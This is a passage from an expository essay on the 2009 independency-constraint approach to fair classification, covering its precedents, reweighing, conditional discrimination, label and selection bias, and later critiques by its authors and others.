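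Other later papers are connected to the December paper through related work from Eindhoven. In reviewing earlier research, Zafar and colleagues discuss Kamiran and Calders's February 2009 paper and the one by Calders and Verwer, but not the December paper. Kamishima and colleagues call Calders and Verwer's method "pioneering". Both groups name the difference in positive rates after Calders and Verwer, although it is the same quantity as the December paper's dependency.

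Dwork and colleagues do not cite Calders, Kamiran or Pechenizkiy, even though redlining is one of the abuses they want to prevent. They may still have seen the work, but there is no sign that they took statistical parity from it.

### A precedent from 1971

Researchers in educational testing had considered similar conditions long before. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded universities, they began to ask how to measure whether a test was unfair. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace this research and find that parts of it "foreshadow current formal work".

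In 1971, Darlington compared four criteria for a culturally fair test. The fourth required zero correlation between test scores and membership of a cultural group. Hutchinson and Mitchell see demographic parity in this criterion, but report that Darlington introduced it without dwelling on it. They also class it as weaker than independence, though equivalent when the two variables have a joint normal distribution.

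With two groups, zero correlation means that average scores are equal, but different shares of each group may still pass. If the score is just pass or fail, the average score is the pass rate, and Darlington's criterion becomes the independency constraint. The 2009 constraint is therefore a special case of his criterion, though he did not develop the criterion into a method for making decisions. His criterion is even closer to Zafar and colleagues' constraint. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so applying his criterion to distances from a decision boundary gives their constraint with c = 0.

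The rival condition has an older and more exact precedent. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that Cole had defined equal opportunity in 1973 and that Petersen and Novick had considered equalized odds in 1976. Interest in such formal definitions then collapsed, partly because nobody could settle which to use.

In 1981 the US Employment Service came close to imposing equal rates on a large scale when it began to report each person's test result as a percentile within their own ethnic group. If the test-takers resemble the people used to set the percentiles, about the same share of every group will pass any cut-off. The practice, known as race-norming, became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Feldman and colleagues' repair also keeps people's rank within their group and puts the groups on a common scale.

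### Reweighing after 2009

Reweighing has been taken up separately from the rest of the paper, usually with credit to a later one. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in machine learning, credits it in its documentation to the journal paper by Kamiran and Calders, which it dates to 2012, the year of the printed volume. But Kamiran and Calders themselves write that the method "was first proposed" in the December 2009 paper. The toolkit does follow the journal version in attaching the weights to the examples instead of resampling.

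Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, extended the method to regression, which predicts a number, such as a student's grade average. The original weights depend on how many people share a group and a label. With continuous numbers, each value may occur only once, so Xi and Yu estimate how densely the data cluster around it. One version counts the neighbours within a fixed radius, and the other adds up smooth curves centred on the data points. The formula is otherwise unchanged, and the sensitive attribute can also be continuous, such as age.

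However, they reject demographic parity in favour of separation, the general form of equalized odds, and assume that the training labels are accurate and fair, whereas Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy designed reweighing for data in which the link between group and label was unjustified.

Xi and Yu prove that the same weights can achieve separation if, among people with the same label, the other attributes are unrelated to the group. Reweighing removes the link between group and label, so under this assumption the group gives no information about the label beyond what the other attributes provide. A model that learns the weighted data perfectly will therefore not use the group. Since people with the same label have the same mix of other attributes in both groups, they also receive the same mix of predictions, as separation requires.

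The assumption holds in the earlier example in which everyone with a degree, and nobody else, has a +. Reweighing left the rule "accept people with a degree" in place, with a dependency of 40%, but that rule makes no errors and so satisfies equalized odds. The assumption fails for the ten job applicants, because all three rejected women had applied for education jobs and the one rejected man for a healthcare job. The proof does not apply where other attributes reveal a person's group even among people with the same label, as they often do when there is a redlining effect.

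Xi and Yu tested the method on two real regression datasets, averaging over 20 random splits into training and test data. They used a ratio that equals 1 when predictions satisfy separation. For race in the Communities and Crimes data, the ratio fell from 1.58 to about 1.10, while the share of variation in crime rates that the model explained fell from 63% to about 56%. For race in a dataset of law students' grades, the ratio fell from 1.24 to about 1.03. The new method came closer to separation than three other methods, but none of those was designed to achieve it.

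For ordinary classification with gender as the sensitive attribute, the new method and the original gave the same results to three decimal places. On a heart disease dataset, both methods cut the gap in true positive rates from 12 percentage points to 1 and lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 80.7%. On German Credit, the gap in true positive rates rose from 2.1 points to 3.1, but the average gap across true and false positive rates fell from 7.1 points to 0.4.

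## When equal positive rates are the right demand

The case for the independency constraint is a short argument, and the abstract of *Building classifiers with independency constraints* contains most of it:

1. The recorded labels depend on B, and nothing justifies the dependency.
2. A classifier trained on those labels will reproduce it.
3. The classifier's predictions should therefore have no dependency on B.
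4. Among classifiers without dependency, the most accurate is the best.

The Eindhoven experiments support the claim that classifiers reproduce the dependency. The further claim that the dependency should be exactly zero is less secure, because it assumes that fair labels would give both groups the same positive rate. If fair labels would still leave a gap, closing it can do harm. In medical simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, for example, reweighing made classifiers miss more of a minority's true cases. The argument also assumes that the right people are in the data and that accuracy is a reliable guide even when some labels are wrong.

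### Gaps with an explanation

Kamiran and Calders conceded at the end of their journal paper that the constraint is often "too strong". If many more men than women have had two or more car accidents, an insurer who turns down drivers with that record will refuse more men than women. Kamiran and Calders find this acceptable because past accidents explain the difference. To equalise the rates, the insurer would have to refuse women with clean records or insure men with bad ones.

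Some of the laws that Kamiran and Calders cite in support of their work also do not require equal rates. The US Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do substantially equal jobs in the same workplace, so average pay can still differ if men and women hold different jobs. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even though men have more accidents. Like assumption A2, that ruling prevents the use of sex, but insurers can still use accident records.

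In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders set out to remove only the part of a gap that has no acceptable explanation. They illustrate the method with 2,000 applicants to an imaginary university:

| | Women who applied | Women accepted | Men who applied | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
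| Both | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The dependency is 22 percentage points. Part of it arises because most women applied to medicine, which is harder to get into. To measure that part, Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate how many men and women the university would have accepted if each programme had accepted both at the same rate. They set that rate to the average of the programme's existing rates for men and women, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The university would then have accepted 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of the women and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of the men. So the choice of programme explains 12 points, and the other 10 are "bad" discrimination.

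Using each programme's actual acceptance rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. But this would count some of the discrimination as a property of the programme, because medicine's actual rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the university treats worse. The simple average avoids this problem if, as Žliobaitė and colleagues assume, the university scores applicants fairly, adds a fixed bonus for men, deducts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold.

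Their remedy, local massaging, changes labels within each programme until both sexes have the average rate. Here 50 women gain a + and 50 men lose one. Ordinary massaging would change 110 labels for each sex to bring both to 30%, and by this standard the extra 60 swaps discriminate against men. Žliobaitė and colleagues found such overcorrection on the Census Income dataset. When they treated marital status as an explanation, ordinary massaging and preferential sampling left men worse off than comparable women. Treating working hours or age as the explanation showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

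Equal overall rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose the acceptance rates in the table stay the same, but 800 men and 200 women apply to medicine, and 200 men and 800 women apply to computer science. The university now accepts 31% of the women and 29% of the men. Each programme still favours men by 10 points, yet the independency constraint would require the university to accept fewer women or more men.

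With the conditional approach, it is hard to decide what counts as an explanation. The family relationship attribute in Census Income statistically explains much of the income gap between the sexes, but only because it reveals a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a lawsuit against a large consultancy that used criminal records to screen job candidates. The records correlated with race, and the court judged them irrelevant to the screening, so the firm could not use them to justify the racial gap. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore leave the choice of explanatory attributes to the law or to experts in the field.

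They also assume that all the bad discrimination in the records is direct. If the university had made medicine harder to enter because so many women wanted to study it, their method would count the resulting gap as explained. The unconditional constraint would remove that gap, along with any legitimate one. This makes it safer for someone who distrusts every available explanation, though the conditional version is better when there is good reason to accept one.

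### Accuracy against doubtful labels

Assumption A1 ranks classifiers by their agreement with labels that may be wrong. Kamiran and Calders defended this by arguing that any other measure would need assumptions about which people have the wrong label. Their theorem on how much accuracy is lost by removing dependency helps show how far this defence holds.

To reduce the dependency of a perfect classifier while keeping the number of positive predictions fixed, the cheapest change is to accept M more people in the disadvantaged group and M fewer outside it. All 2M changes count as errors, so accuracy falls by 2M / n, where n is the number of people. Dividing this by the fall in dependency, which is the same as for M swaps in massaging, gives

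accuracy lost = 2 × share(b) × share(not b) × dependency removed

Whether the 20-point loss in accuracy for the ten job applicants is real depends on which labels were wrong. Suppose that one woman was wrongly denied a + and one man was wrongly given one. The classifier that copies the records is then right about eight of the ten people. If the new classifier gives this woman a + and this man a −, it is right about all ten. If it changes the labels of a different woman and a different man instead, it is right about only six. Its accuracy measured against the records is 80% in both cases, so we can't use that figure to determine which change is better.

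Removing a dependency reduces measured accuracy less for a real classifier than for a perfect one, because some of the changed predictions were already wrong. If a classifier is right with probability a, changing a random prediction introduces an error with probability a and corrects one with probability 1 − a, so the expected loss of accuracy per change is 2a − 1. At 85% accuracy this is 0.7, so removing a 40-point dependency between equally large groups lowers accuracy by 14 points instead of 20. Changing the least certain predictions first reduces the loss further, and in Kamiran and Calders's tests on Census Income it did considerably better than changing predictions at random. These losses are still measured against the recorded labels, however.

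Favier and colleagues, including Calders, later assumed a "fair world" that the biased data distort, and judged a classifier by its accuracy in that world. Accuracy and fairness then need not conflict, because the most accurate classifier is the one that best reproduces the fair world. Kamiran and Calders had tried to avoid this approach in their 2012 defence, and they were right that it requires assumptions about who has the wrong label. But choosing a classifier by its accuracy on biased records also requires such assumptions, because it treats every departure from the records as an error.

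### Careless choices within a group

A firm could meet the constraint by hiring the best 30% of its male applicants and a random 30% of its female applicants. Dwork and colleagues warned that someone could deliberately choose weak candidates from a group and later cite their failure as a reason to reject the group. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that a firm can also choose poorly without malice, when it has too little data on a group to tell the strong candidates from the weak ones.

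The 2009 paper partly addresses this by requiring accuracy as well as equal rates, since careless choices lower accuracy. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) examined whether this is enough. They say a classifier "cherry-picks" if it accepts one person and rejects another from the same group who is more likely to deserve a +. They considered classifiers that maximise a measure of quality minus a penalty for the gap between groups, and proved that whether these classifiers cherry-pick depends on how the gap is defined.

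When discrimination is measured by the gap between groups in positive rates, in true positive rates alone or in false positive rates alone, there is always a best classifier that does not cherry-pick. It ranks the people in each group by their probability of deserving a + and sets a separate cut-off for each group. This holds for any quality measure that never falls when a classifier gets more labels of both kinds right.

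Separate cut-offs require the classifier to know a person's group, which assumption A2 forbids. Ruling them out can make the classifier much worse. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a degree, and only a degree earns a +. With separate cut-offs, a classifier could accept 40 of the men with degrees, all 20 women with degrees and 20 women without. It would classify 80% of people correctly and would never prefer a less deserving person to a more deserving one of the same sex.

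Suppose the classifier can use only the degree. If it accepts a share x of people with degrees and a share y of the others, it accepts 0.6x + 0.4y of the men and 0.2x + 0.8y of the women. These are equal only if x = y, so the classifier has to ignore the degree. To fill the same 80 places it must choose at random, so it is right about only 52% of people and passes over men and women with degrees for others without. Richer data reduce the effect, because the classifier can then favour traits that are more common among women, but those traits may have nothing to do with merit. In this setting, A2 makes the objection much stronger than it is against equal positive rates alone.

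Other definitions of the gap, such as a difference in precision (the share of accepted people who deserve it), can make cherry-picking unavoidable even with separate cut-offs. Suppose a university admits 20 women, of whom 18 will graduate, while 60% of the men it admits will. To lower the women's precision from 90% to 60%, it could admit 60 more women, each with an even chance of graduating, or 10 more who are certain to drop out. Both options are equally fair by this measure, but a university that wants to keep its numbers down would prefer the second.

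Favier and Calders proved that for criteria such as precision, there is some division into groups and some quality measure for which every optimal classifier involves cherry-picking. The proof assumes that the population can be split as finely as one likes and that the criterion varies among the best classifiers. They do not claim that this happens for every pair of groups or every quality measure, and how often it happens in practice is still unknown. They expect it to be common enough, since the proof relies on a minority for whom classifiers work less well than for the majority.

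Equalized odds has a similar problem. As the cut-off for a group moves, the group's true positive rate and false positive rate trace out a curve. According to Favier and Calders, Hardt and colleagues showed that unless the two groups' curves cross, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds only by making deliberate errors or by treating everybody alike. The charge of carelessness therefore applies more strongly to equalized odds than to equal positive rates.

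Favier and Calders published the work in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2025. They advise practitioners to stop optimising for fairness during training. They recommend first building a classifier with reliable probabilities, then correcting for bias openly when turning those probabilities into decisions. This is nearly the opposite of massaging and reweighing, which correct the data first.

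### Wrong labels or missing people

The remaining objection is that zero dependency may be the wrong target even in a world where both groups deserve the same rate. Favier and colleagues distinguish two ways data can misrepresent such a world. Under label bias, the right people are in the data but some have the wrong label. Their example is a US health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate their needs. Because the health system had spent less on black patients than on other patients with the same needs, the labels understated how ill black patients were.

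In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Favier and colleagues suspect that its fraud data suffered from selection bias, meaning that it contained the wrong mix of people. The data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report people of other nationalities.

Label bias leaves people's other attributes unchanged, so a classifier's dependency is the same on the biased data as in the fair world. If the groups' positive rates are equal in the fair world, the right target for dependency is zero, although a method still has to correct the right people. The argument for the constraint is strongest in this case.

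Selection bias is different, as Calders showed in his keynote *Unfair you say?* (2024). Suppose there are four women and four men, and two in each group deserve a +. One undeserving woman and one deserving man decide not to apply. The data now contain three women, two of them deserving, and three men, one of them deserving. Every label is correct, but the dependency is 33 points in the women's favour. If 60 people apply in these proportions for 30 places, 20 women and 10 men deserve a place. Equal rates give each sex 15 places, so at least five deserving women lose out to undeserving men.

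Calders calls the reasoning behind this outcome a "logical error". An analyst sees that sex and label are dependent in the data, assumes that they are independent in a fair world, and concludes that predictions on the data should be independent of sex. This does not follow, because the data no longer contain the same mix of people as the fair world. When weak female candidates stay away, the remaining women have better attributes on average, and a fair classifier will rate them higher. Favier and colleagues proved that if selection raised one group's positive rate without raising the other's, and people's attributes carry some information about their labels, a classifier that perfectly recovers the fair world will show a gap on the biased data.

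They use this result to explain an earlier simulation by Wick and colleagues. As selection bias grew, methods that aimed for equal rates on the biased data moved further from the fair world. One method held steady because it measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample. That sample had no labels, so it may be easier to obtain than corrected records.

Data can sometimes rule out an account of the bias. Favier and colleagues invented a dataset of 100 people in which 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a +:

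| Degree | Men with a + | Women with a + |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

Suppose bias changed labels at rates that depend only on a person's sex and the label they deserved. All the men with doctorates have a + and none with bachelor's degrees do, so the men's labels must be correct. Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have a +, so bias removed at most a third of the positive labels that women deserved. At most 15 of the 37 women (41%) therefore deserved one. If men and women had deserved positive labels at equal rates, this kind of bias could not have produced the data.

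The data do fit a world in which people with the same degree deserve the same chances and bias removed a third of the positive labels that women deserved. In that world the fair gap is 45/63 − 15/37, or about 31 points, compared with 44 in the records. A classifier with zero dependency would remove the fair gap as well as the part caused by bias. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because any dataset could have come from a world with equal rates through some pattern of selection.

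Calders's talk includes another small dataset, in which three of four women and four of seven men have a positive label. If the other attributes explain the gap, he would leave the data alone. If only qualified women applied, he would resample the data before training, much as the 2009 paper did. If the labels reflect discrimination against men, he would use affirmative action. A remedy chosen for the wrong cause makes matters worse or leaves the bias in place.

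### The authors' later views

In 2021 Pechenizkiy told Eindhoven University of Technology that ethics could no longer be "a mere afterthought to an optimization problem". He said that notions of fairness conflict, that learning an unbiased model requires access to the sensitive information, and that these problems involve philosophy and law as well as computer science. He remained confident in technical work, though, and wanted researchers to "stop blaming the data" and make AI trustworthy by design.

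In *Introduction to The Special Section on Bias and Fairness in AI* (2021), Calders, Ntoutsi, Pechenizkiy and colleagues noted that much of the research since the 2009 paper had also treated fairness as a constraint on optimisation. They added that researchers still did not fully understand which remedies for bias are justified.

Calders went further in the 2024 keynote. The 2009 paper had framed the task as choosing a fairness measure and optimising it while keeping accuracy as high as possible, and he now called this the "Old Way". He concluded that a purely technological solution is impossible, because people have to supply the assumptions about what a fair world looks like and how the data came to differ from it. His closing slide defined ethical machine learning as "maximizing accuracy in a fair world". Under that definition, equal positive rates may be a feature of the fair world, but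 someone has to argue for that in each case.
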